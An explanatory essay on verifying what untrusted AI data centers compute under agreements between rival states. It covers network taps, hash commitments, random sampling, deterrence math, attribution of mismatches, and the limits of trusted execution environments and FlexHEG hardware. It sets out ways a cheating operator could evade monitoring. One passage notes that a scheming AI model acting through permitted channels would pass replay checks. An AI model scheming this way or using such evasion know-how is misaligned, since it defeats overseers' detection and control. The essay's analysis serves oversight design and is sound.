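# Verifying AI computation in a data center whose operator is not trusted

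## What a verifier wants to know about an AI data center

AI compute verification is the attempt to establish from outside what the machines in an AI data center are computing, when the operator may be lying and will not share its files. Most of the designs date from 2025 and 2026, and they are usually intended for agreements between hostile states.

Suppose the United States and China agree that only approved AI models may run in either country, whether for customers or for a company's internal use. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this as one of several illustrative rules, alongside a list of forbidden uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Under such a rule, American officials would want to know about places like Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner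 Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile based partly on satellite images, puts the site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). Chinese officials would also want to know about Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity based on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Neither company would hand over its models, code or customers' data to prove that it was following the rule.

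Neither side can learn much from looking at the buildings. Satellite images give a fair idea of a site's size and power supply, but one site can run many jobs at once or serve several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Verification was easier in nuclear arms control because an x-ray can reveal a missile, whereas it cannot distinguish an approved AI model from a forbidden one. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, a precedent that *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's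 proposal, uses.

A verifier could not learn enough from testing the other side's public chatbots either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives several reasons. Such tests would miss any system the public cannot reach, a dishonest operator might recognize the tester and serve a well-behaved model, and good answers reveal little about how the model was trained.

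### Prover and verifier

Researchers call the two parties the prover and the verifier. The prover owns and operates the monitored facility and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier wants independent evidence for those claims. Under a reciprocal agreement between states, each state is both prover and verifier. The prover can also be a private company, and the same methods could be used between two rival AI labs or between a regulator and a firm.

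Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and wants to break the rules undetected. The verifier is another such bloc, and is willing to use the inspections to steal the prover's models. A workable scheme therefore has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. Much of its engineering protects the prover, because the prover can refuse to sign the agreement.

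### Chips, networks and fingerprints

AI models run on accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are others. An accelerator needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, as USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, explains. Servers sit in metal cabinets called racks, and operators wire racks together into larger groups, often called pods. One Huawei system links 384 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. These groupings matter because a monitoring scheme must set its boundary around some unit of hardware, and Cankaya leaves the size of that unit for the two parties to negotiate.

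A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training is the computation that sets the weights, using huge amounts of data. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, so provers guard the weights closely. Inference is the use of the finished model. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able".

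Training and inference look different from outside. In inference, a request comes in and a stream of tokens goes out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each token often carries about 200 bytes of packaging. In training, thousands of chips typically exchange data constantly, with long stretches of work between saved versions of the model, so a verifier has no simple pair of request and response to check.

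The two kinds of work also rely on different networks. The frontend network connects users and management tools to the accelerators, while the backend network carries high-speed traffic among the accelerators themselves. *AI Use Case and Reference Design*, a manual from the network equipment maker Juniper, describes a typical arrangement. Engineers call traffic between the facility and the outside world "north-south" and traffic among the machines inside "east-west". Backend links carry far more data and tolerate less delay. Much of that data is tensors, arrays of intermediate numbers that mean little on their own. Prompts and answers travel over the frontend, so Cankaya puts the main recording devices there.

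Cankaya and colleagues propose recording traffic at the outer boundary. They acknowledge that this does not directly prevent a hidden computation, but it is meant to keep the results from getting out.

Recording the traffic also creates a problem, because the traffic contains many secrets. The usual solution is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The standard function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a completely different string that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two files that produce the same string.

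Now suppose that a machine at Horinger answers a customer on Monday, and the verifier receives only the hash of the answer. Months later the verifier asks to have that answer checked. Huawei must produce the original file, because a doctored one would give a different hash. A hash that pins down a record in this way is a commitment. (If the record is short enough to guess, an outsider can hash the guesses and compare, so textbook commitment schemes mix in a random string first.)

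A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since Monday, but not that the record was accurate on Monday or that it covers everything the chips did that day.

### Four questions

Baker and colleagues organize these matters into a framework that much of the later work has adopted. Organizations would first declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for, down to the weights, data and code, using technology that keeps the contents hidden from the verifier. The verifier must then establish four things.

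| Question | Label in Baker and colleagues | How a state could break the approved-models rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as declared? | 1.A | The log names an approved model, but another model wrote the answers. |
| Does the declared work comply with the rules? | 1.B | The log is honest, but the model never received approval. |
| Did known facilities do work that nobody declared? | 2.A | The log shows idle chips that were in fact training a new model. |
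| Are there facilities that nobody declared? | 2.B | A data center missing from the declaration runs whatever its owner likes. |

Satisfactory answers to all four questions are enough to establish compliance, because if every declared use is accurately described and compliant, and there are no undeclared uses in known or unknown places, then every use complies. Satisfactory answers to only three give much less assurance, because a prover who means to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance at the weakest point. Baker and colleagues add that even this estimate can be too high, because a prover might spread small violations over several of the questions.

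Baker and colleagues also limit the framework to large-scale activity, meaning work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. This spares small users from intrusion, but it leaves a gap in the example, because a state could run an unapproved model on far fewer chips. Methods that rely on sampling and rough measurement may not be able to tell a small violation from noise. Baker and colleagues think that recording network traffic, or using security features in the chips, might extend verification to small-scale use of the most advanced models.

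The systems that researchers have designed for untrusted data centers mainly address 1.A and 2.A. Cankaya and colleagues focus on those two. They treat 1.B as a later step that draws on the evidence they collect, and they do not address 2.B, the search for unknown facilities. 1.A and 2.A can also be studied separately. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, assumes that the declared computation really ran (1.A) and studies whether a power meter could reveal additional work (2.A).

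Verification can show whether an operator followed the rules, but not whether the rules are good. A verifier might establish beyond doubt that only approved models ran, even though the approval process had let a dangerous one through. Baker and colleagues treat writing effective rules as a separate open problem.

### What "low-trust" means

Verification is low-trust if the verifier can reach a sound verdict without trusting the prover's word, chips or software, and the prover can permit the checks without trusting the verifier's honesty or equipment. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes such a design and gives the central condition as not "requiring either party to trust the other's hardware". Cankaya is stricter and distrusts any chip, even an inspected one, unless the relying party's own country made and assembled it.

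Each side still has to trust its own computers. Both also have to trust a few parts simple enough to examine under a microscope, such as the fused glass fibers that copy a light signal from one cable into two, and the guards, cameras and sensors around the site. Cankaya wants the verifier to be very likely to catch any evasion big enough to matter, without the monitoring making the facility easier to rob. The first aim assumes that a cheating state badly wants to stay hidden.

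An ordinary company audit falls well short of the standard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that audits by people require some access and some trust. A firm lets auditors in because contracts and courts bind them, and the auditors believe most of what they find because forging a whole set of books is hard and risky. But contracts and courts don't protect the firm from a foreign intelligence service, and auditors can't count on forgery being hard and risky when a government colludes with its own companies.

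Many recent AI chips offer Confidential Computing, which shields a program and its data from whoever owns the machine. Baker and colleagues observe that people mostly use it to protect a cloud customer from the cloud provider. In the Horinger case, though, the customer and the provider may be working together, and an outside party needs the assurance. Aarne proposes, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, to treat "verifiability" as a security property in its own right, meaning that an operator or user can make checkable claims about a data center to third parties. The same chip features might help with that, since they can also let two parties run an agreed test on each other's secret data. But the UN board doubts that this protection would hold against every state.

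Checking a chip's location is a narrower task still. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a condensed version of an earlier MIRI report, distinguishes knowing where AI chips are from knowing how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. For example, every chip at Horinger could be at its recorded location and still be running a forbidden model.

Experts disagree about whether anyone can build verification to the low-trust standard. For mechanisms built into or around the hardware, the UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is closer to the optimistic end. It says states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, for instance by using special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a separate, mutually verified facility for the confidential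 analysis. The more detailed designs are still unfinished. Cankaya's is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in it.

### From record to verdict

That draft joins the main pieces into a chain: record, contain, challenge, re-run, disclose. Cankaya sums up the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The chain is easiest to understand by following a single request through it.

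A customer's question enters the facility over a frontend cable. A network tap, a device that copies the cable's traffic, hashes everything that passes, including the question and later the answer, without identifying which bytes belong to which request. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the originals. This record is of little use if data can leave the building by an unmonitored route, so physical containment has to make the monitored cables the only route across the perimeter.

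Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The data goes into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers inside the prover's facility where each side has equipment it trusts. These computers re-run the declared computation, with the declared model and the recorded question, to check whether it produces the recorded answer. The conference paper on unexplained information justifies this step by arguing that the better a permitted computation predicts the data that left the facility, the less room that data has for the results of undeclared work.

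The auditing computers also check that the request follows the rules, for example that the model is on the approved list. If the two sides' machines produce the same verdict, they send it over a link that both parties can watch. When nothing is wrong, the verifier may learn only which of its hashes passed.

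## Two parties that distrust each other, and why being caught once matters

The auditing computers check only a small random sample of what the taps record, so they would never check most of a cheating operator's false records. Cankaya argues that a sample is still enough. This argument depends on what the two sides want, and above all on how much a cheating state wants to avoid detection.

### What each side might try

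A cheating prover wants to run forbidden work undetected. Cankaya thinks the hardest case to catch is a prover that secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The model, code and chips are all legitimate, so only the prompts and answers reveal the misuse. A system that can catch this by re-running declared work to explain the recorded traffic can also catch an unapproved model or a hidden training run.

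If the prover switched the monitoring off, the verifier would notice, because it expects a steady supply of hashes from the taps and verdicts from the audits. To avoid detection, the prover would have to take over the verifier's equipment, and perhaps a third party's, and make it produce output plausible enough to survive later audits. An attacker may therefore prefer to target the supply chain, the construction of the site or the installed devices. Cankaya names physical security and random inspections as the main defenses against such attacks, but has not yet worked out how to secure each stage.

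The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. The verifier has a legitimate reason to place its own devices where the prover's weights, code and training data pass by, but it could use that access to steal them. Stolen data could leave over the fiber link that carries the hashes, through a covert channel across the perimeter, or with the help of a compromised inspector or guard. To protect the link, the design gives the prover a copy of everything the taps send. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares the two, which reveals any extra data. To make inspectors harder to recruit as spies, the prover can insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

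A malicious verifier could also leak data by making its own equipment fail. Suppose it rigs its machine in the auditing environment to give a wrong result. The machines then disagree and there is no verdict, which reveals to the verifier one bit of the data its machine had access to. Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter, and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before suspecting someone.

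The prover can therefore accept almost no leakage. The verifier can tolerate missing many violations, as long as the prover expects that the verifier would eventually catch one.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers traditionally design for two kinds of dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything. Protocols that protect against semi-honest parties are fast but give a weak guarantee, while those that protect against malicious parties are often too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) defined a type in between, the covert adversary, which will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who may well cheat but would find the embarrassment of being caught too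 damaging.

Their definition gives each protocol a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a party's strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The factor multiplies p because nobody can catch a party more often than it cheats. A factor of 1 means the honest parties catch every attempt to cheat, while a factor of one half allows up to half of attempts to succeed, and a successful cheater may learn the other side's secrets.

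The weaker guarantee lets the protocol use much less computation. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies are enough for a deterrence factor of one half, and ten raise it to about nine tenths. Protecting each input takes a number of extra steps similar to the number of copies.

Aumann and Lindell's definition guarantees a chance of detection, but leaves open whether that chance will frighten anyone. Cankaya adds the stakes. The monitoring deters cheating when

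*probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.*

For example, if a hidden training run is worth 10 to a state and the state would lose 50 if exposed, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. If the run is worth 60, even certain detection would not deter it.

In ordinary cybersecurity the attacker has the advantage. It can try thousands of times, a failed attempt costs it little, and it needs to succeed only once. Cankaya argues that an agreement between states reverses this. With the implicit steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

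1. A state that has joined an agreement wants any cheating to stay hidden, even if it has the best hackers in the world.
2. Exposure would cost it dearly, so it can't treat a failed attempt as practice.
3. Cheating on a useful scale takes many separate acts, and every one of them has to get past every layer of monitoring.
4. The prover can't predict which records the verifier will check, or what better software the verifier may later run on the old ones.
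5. The verifier therefore needs to catch only one act, and can do so with checks that miss most of them.

The argument also depends on the verifier recognizing that what it has caught is cheating, and on punishment following soon enough to matter. Cankaya acknowledges both conditions, but both are hard to meet.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a share p of the prover's records are false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an honest record. The chance that all n checks do so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

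P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier makes 300 checks, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean checks rule out a false-record rate of 1% or more at about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more at the same confidence takes 3,000 checks, and in general, ruling out a rate of p or more takes about 3/p checks.

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
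|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not depend on the facility's size. If one record in a hundred is false, a random check has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding a false one, whether the site produced a million records or ten billion. This is why Cankaya expects monitoring costs to stay low as data centers grow, and why sampling could make slow methods such as zero-knowledge proofs practical.

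But the same share of violations means more hidden work in a bigger facility. Cankaya's reference case is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. A violation rate of 0.1% would mean 17 million forbidden requests a day. At a third of that rate, there would still be more than 5 million a day, and about a 37% chance that 3,000 checks would catch none of them. A verifier that wanted to limit the number of violations, rather than their share, would have to make more checks as the facility grew.

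The longer a prover keeps cheating, the more likely it is to be caught. If it falsifies 0.1% of its records and the verifier makes 100 checks a day, its risk of being caught at least once is about 10% on the first day and reaches 95% after 30 days, or 3,000 checks.

The formula assumes that records are chosen at random and that the prover can't influence the choice. One reader of Cankaya's draft worried that the prover would have too much say in the sampling procedure, how hashes map onto jobs, and the tolerance for faults. The formula also assumes that the prover can't alter a record after learning of the challenge, which the commitments are meant to prevent. Work that left no record can't be sampled, however many checks the verifier makes.

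Finally, every check has to detect a violation when it examines one. If each check detects only half of them, at random, the verifier needs about 600 checks instead of 300. If the prover has found a kind of violation that the checks never detect, no number of checks will catch it.

### Where deterrence could fail

That last possibility is serious because a state can practice. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could build a replica of the monitoring system, test attacks on it in secret, where failure has no consequences, and then use only the ones that worked reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on getting around verification, which would pay for a lot of practice. Cankaya's answer is that the attacker would still have to find a flaw that open testing had missed, and get through all the layers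 at once on every attempt. Practice can't reveal which records a fair random draw will pick, but it can reveal a blind spot in the equipment that would let the prover cheat whichever records are drawn.

Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single serious violation. Cankaya's examples of forbidden uses include helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear work, where one conversation might be enough. If one request in a million is like this, 3,000 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require about three million checks. Sampling works much better against activities that need many requests, such as a long influence campaign. It is still unclear how much hidden work a treaty could tolerate.

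A state may no longer fear exposure if it is about to leave the agreement anyway, or if it believes it will win the race before anyone can respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based on verification alone may be less stable because a participant could suddenly defect. It also says that an agreement would probably be more stable if it greatly reduced the risk of a catastrophe, because each side would then lose more by abandoning it.

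*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In the main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other side does find out and the race resumes. A secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the pause.

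Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and there is no evidence for their values, but the example shows how little protection monitoring can give if deterrence fails. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country reckless enough to cheat anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring, which would cost more than four times what either country gains from the agreement.

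Monitoring also has to detect cheating before the cheater can overtake its rival. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to overtake a rival that has just paused. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, because both countries have kept adding chips. The monitoring therefore has to become more intensive as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries are willing to pay. The threat to resume the race must also be credible, meaning that the country that kept its word would rather resume than keep waiting.

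Much of the verification literature does not cover how to respond to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations. Baker and colleagues list some options, including sanctions, export controls and breaking the same rule in return. Most of these would hurt both sides, so ideally the threat alone would be enough to deter violations.

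A reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that its threat model leaves out the case where the prover is honest but the AI model is not. If a model schemed through permitted channels, its traffic would match its declared computation, so replay would find nothing wrong. Such a model also might not be deterred by the risk of getting caught.

### Error or cheating?

Some findings will be false alarms, although Gan assumes that all of them are true. Suppose an auditing machine re-runs one of Horinger's answers and gets a different one. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, the auditing software may have misjudged an unusual case, or the operator may have used a forbidden model. The mismatch alone does not show which of these happened. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

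Cankaya counts a challenge as failed outright if the prover can't produce the data behind a hash or produces data that doesn't match it. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical problem. They also have to investigate if the auditing computers disagree with one another, in which case the fault may lie with the verifier.

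A lenient verifier, which attributes most mismatches to malfunction, gives cheaters an excuse. Suppose technical glitches spoil one check in a thousand, so an audit of 3,000 checks typically raises about three false alarms. If the prover also falsifies one record in a thousand, the typical number of mismatches rises to about six. About one honest audit in twelve would have six or more by chance, so a single audit would prove little. Many audits together would reveal the excess, but only if both sides already knew how many false alarms to expect.

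A verifier that treated any mismatch as a violation would have the opposite problem. At the same glitch rate, the sampling formula, with glitches in place of violations, shows that it would accuse a fully compliant prover in 95% of audits. For an honest prover to pass 95% of audits without an alarm, glitches would have to spoil fewer than about one check in 58,000. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even rarer glitches would cause regular alarms, and an agreement that treated each alarm as cheating would soon collapse. Cankaya also cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

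The problem is worse for rules that take judgment to apply. Checking whether a model is on an approved list has a definite answer, but someone has to judge whether a conversation served a forbidden purpose, and Cankaya would give much of that work to AI inspectors. Commenting on Cankaya's draft, a reader named Fowler predicted that these inspectors would flag so many innocent cases that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore the flags. Another commenter added that a cheater would not need to avoid the samples if it kept its violations within the normal level of false alarms, because the verifier would learn to dismiss them.

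I think this objection is the strongest one.

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol never accuse an honest party of cheating. Cankaya relies on the same deterrence but cannot guarantee that there will be no false accusations, because real chips and AI inspectors make mistakes.

In the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating has no way to prove it to an outsider such as a judge. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as an obstacle to many practical uses. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that the honest party also receives a certificate proving the cheating. The honest party can publish the certificate without revealing its own secrets, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter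 cheating. A mismatch in a replay is much weaker evidence than such a certificate, because an outsider would still have to rule out a malfunction.

Cankaya proposes two remedies. Engineers would first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The prover and verifier would then agree on a procedure with more disclosure and investigation at each step, until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. For these steps, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in one narrow area, demand a temporary pause of the computing cluster, and finally impose partial penalties. If the prover refused to cooperate at some stage, the agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation, and the verifier could presume that it hides a worse one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

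Baker and colleagues also consider who is to blame once a violation is certain, since a cloud customer may have deceived the provider, or a company may have deceived its government. They suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations on their own territory. A report would point to the customer or company as the guilty party, while silence could mean that the provider or government was complicit. This would help less in Cankaya's worst case, where the government and its companies are working together.

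Nobody has yet turned these suggestions into a procedure that two rival states could sign. It would need to specify how many mismatches trigger each step, how much the prover must reveal, who decides and how long each step may take. Cankaya treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly political and leaves it out of scope, but asks readers what the field could learn from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The commenter who raised the problem of normal false alarms objected that politics can't settle the whole question, because the detector's error rate limits what any investigation could establish.

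Time limits matter because a careful investigation delays the response. In Gan's example, a one-month delay shortens the period in which the agreement can hold from about 19 months to 15, and a two-month delay shortens it to 11.

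## Relying on the chips themselves: attestation and its limits

A verifier would need much less equipment if the chips at Horinger could reliably report what they were running. Many recent chips come close to this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the chip that protects code and data from the machine's operator. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which hardware and software are running. TEEs are the basis of Confidential Computing, which protects cloud customers. Protecting two rival states from each other is much harder, and Cankaya does not rely on TEEs for it.

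### How a chip attests to its software

Suppose a customer wants to run a program on a cloud provider's machine without letting the provider read or change it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a TEE makes this possible:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
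2. When the TEE starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the TEE keeps in memory. The provider's software cannot read this key.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it. Engineers call these hashes measurements. They cover the firmware (the low-level code that starts the machine), the operating system and the customer's program.
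4. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the measurements and that number. The number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. If everything matches, the customer sends the data through an encrypted channel that only this TEE can open.

A measurement is a hash, so the customer also has to know which software produces it. Trask and colleagues solve this with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get the same file, with the same hash. If someone had substituted another program, one person could expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the result. This doesn't work for the chip's lowest-level code, which is secret. The customer has to trust Intel or AMD for that part of the trusted computing base, the hardware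 and software that the customer's security depends on.

A correct report is also not enough if the software is unsafe. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after the chip has signed the report.

Commercial attestation often covers only part of the system. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, distinguish four levels: the chip, its firmware, the core of the operating system, and all the remaining software. The most basic attestations in use mainly cover the chip and the firmware, and only as they were at launch. Customers often learn little or nothing about the code that runs. Checking compliance with a rule about approved models would require information about that code and the weights it loads.

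### Support in current AI chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) for AI has to cover the host processor, the GPUs and the links between them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 was the first accelerator to offer this protection commercially on a large scale. NVIDIA has since extended it from single GPUs to whole racks.

| NVIDIA generation | What the protection can cover | Main gap |
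|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | One GPU and its host processor, or a whole group of linked GPUs that serves a single customer | No encryption on the direct links between GPUs |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Groups of up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links | No attestation of the software that controls the switches between GPUs |
| Vera Rubin | A full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors | Attesting to so many parts as one system |

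Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, identified the Blackwell gap on a B300 server, where a customer can verify the processor and the GPUs but not the switch-control program or the routes it sets up. They also report that the GPU's memory relies on access controls rather than encryption, whereas *Confidential LLM Inference* had said Blackwell chips would encrypt it.

For the newer Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA advertises protection across the whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that every connection inside is encrypted. But the program for an NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) still listed attesting to dozens of GPUs, processors and switches together as a challenge. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so a verifier would need attestations that cover many racks at once.

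The protection does not slow the chips down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 server with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Yin and Wang measured larger losses for inference on the B300, 13–27%, although the GPUs' own calculations ran at almost full speed. Most of the delay came from moving data between the host and the GPUs, and changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one type of test. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on speed.

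### The case for building on TEEs

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a MIRI fellowship, argues that treaty verification could build on products that companies already sell. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, run AI services inside TEEs to prove to users that the company cannot read their chats. The user's app checks an attestation before it sends anything, and an auditor could run the same check. The company could also program the software to enforce rules, for example by running every request through a safety filter and recording it in a tamper-evident log. The attestation would show that this software was running, so the auditor would not have to read anyone's chats. Gloria Z offers this as a response to people who think preventing misuse of AI requires mass surveillance.

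Companies also have commercial reasons to improve the technology. To sell a private AI service, they have to make TEEs work for models too large for one chip and let outsiders audit the software without learning trade secrets, both of which a treaty would require. Gloria Z concedes, however, that a company gains little from securing its service against a hostile state, and that routine checks and updates are easy to neglect.

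Trask and colleagues tested a TEE with two organizations that wanted to keep secrets from each other. Google DeepMind wanted to protect the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, wanted to keep its private test questions from Google, because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. The two sides checked the attestation of an H100 TEE in Google's cloud and then sent in the weights and the questions. The software ran only code that both sides had approved. It also let either side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only functions that could not send data out. The evaluators received overall scores, and the TEE was then shut down.

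This is close to what a verifier needs to do, which is run an agreed test on data that the other side will not show. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' secrecy depended on the chip makers not helping Google. Trask and colleagues say that the protection fails if the cloud provider and the manufacturer collude.

### FlexHEG: a security processor for each accelerator

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding stronger security hardware to AI chips through a system called FlexHEG, which has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small chip with a public design, would monitor an accelerator and check its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware would reveal any attempt to tamper with it. The guarantee processor could, for example, sign a certificate that a training run had stayed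 below a computing limit, without disclosing anything else about the run. The parties could update the rules, but only with the approvals they had agreed on in advance.

In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component that the guarantee processor can read, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the accelerator to report its own activity. For agreements that also need to prevent future violations, the enclosure could destroy the accelerator when it detects tampering, for instance with a voltage surge. The enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

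Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. An add-on version, which might replace the card that connects each accelerator to the network, would be faster to deploy. The prototype they mention only measures power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. It classifies on-chip metering of computation, including FlexHEG, as still requiring research and development.

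Rival states would also have to trust the security hardware itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report, suggests that they could review an existing design together, create a new one together, or duplicate the important parts. With duplication, each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Several nested enclosures could protect the mechanism that compares the outputs.

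The companion report also suggests testing one in a thousand of the finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them would be about 63%, though the test would still have to detect the flaw.

### When the operator is a state

Cloud customers can reasonably assume that their provider and the chip maker will not conspire against them, but in Cankaya's worst case, a government and its companies collude. Huawei runs Horinger and would also be the manufacturer of any Ascend chips there. Chinese officials would have a similar problem with any NVIDIA, Intel or AMD chips at Colossus 2, because all three companies are American. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's certification keys can produce a valid report about any software, without having the chip that supposedly signed it. Gloria Z considers this the hardest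 part of TEEs to accept.

The operator also has the chips in its own building, where it can attack them physically. Gloria Z thinks a state could probably defeat today's TEEs this way, and Petrie and Aarne reach a similar conclusion about today's best secure enclosures.

Even a genuine attestation covers only the software inside one TEE, and the same machine could run something else alongside it. Gloria Z gives a rough example. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a hidden 1% of the capacity could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

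If the two states tried to avoid these problems by agreeing on a chip that both could trust, they would have to establish that it contained no backdoor. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's protection works, and they describe the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Ordinary factory tests check that a chip does what it should, but they don't rule out that it also does something else. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip without adding components or altering the layout, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

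Someone could make such changes at many points in the supply chain. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip design companies no longer have factories and rely on foreign ones, especially for the most advanced chips. A state might therefore distrust even a chip its own engineers designed.

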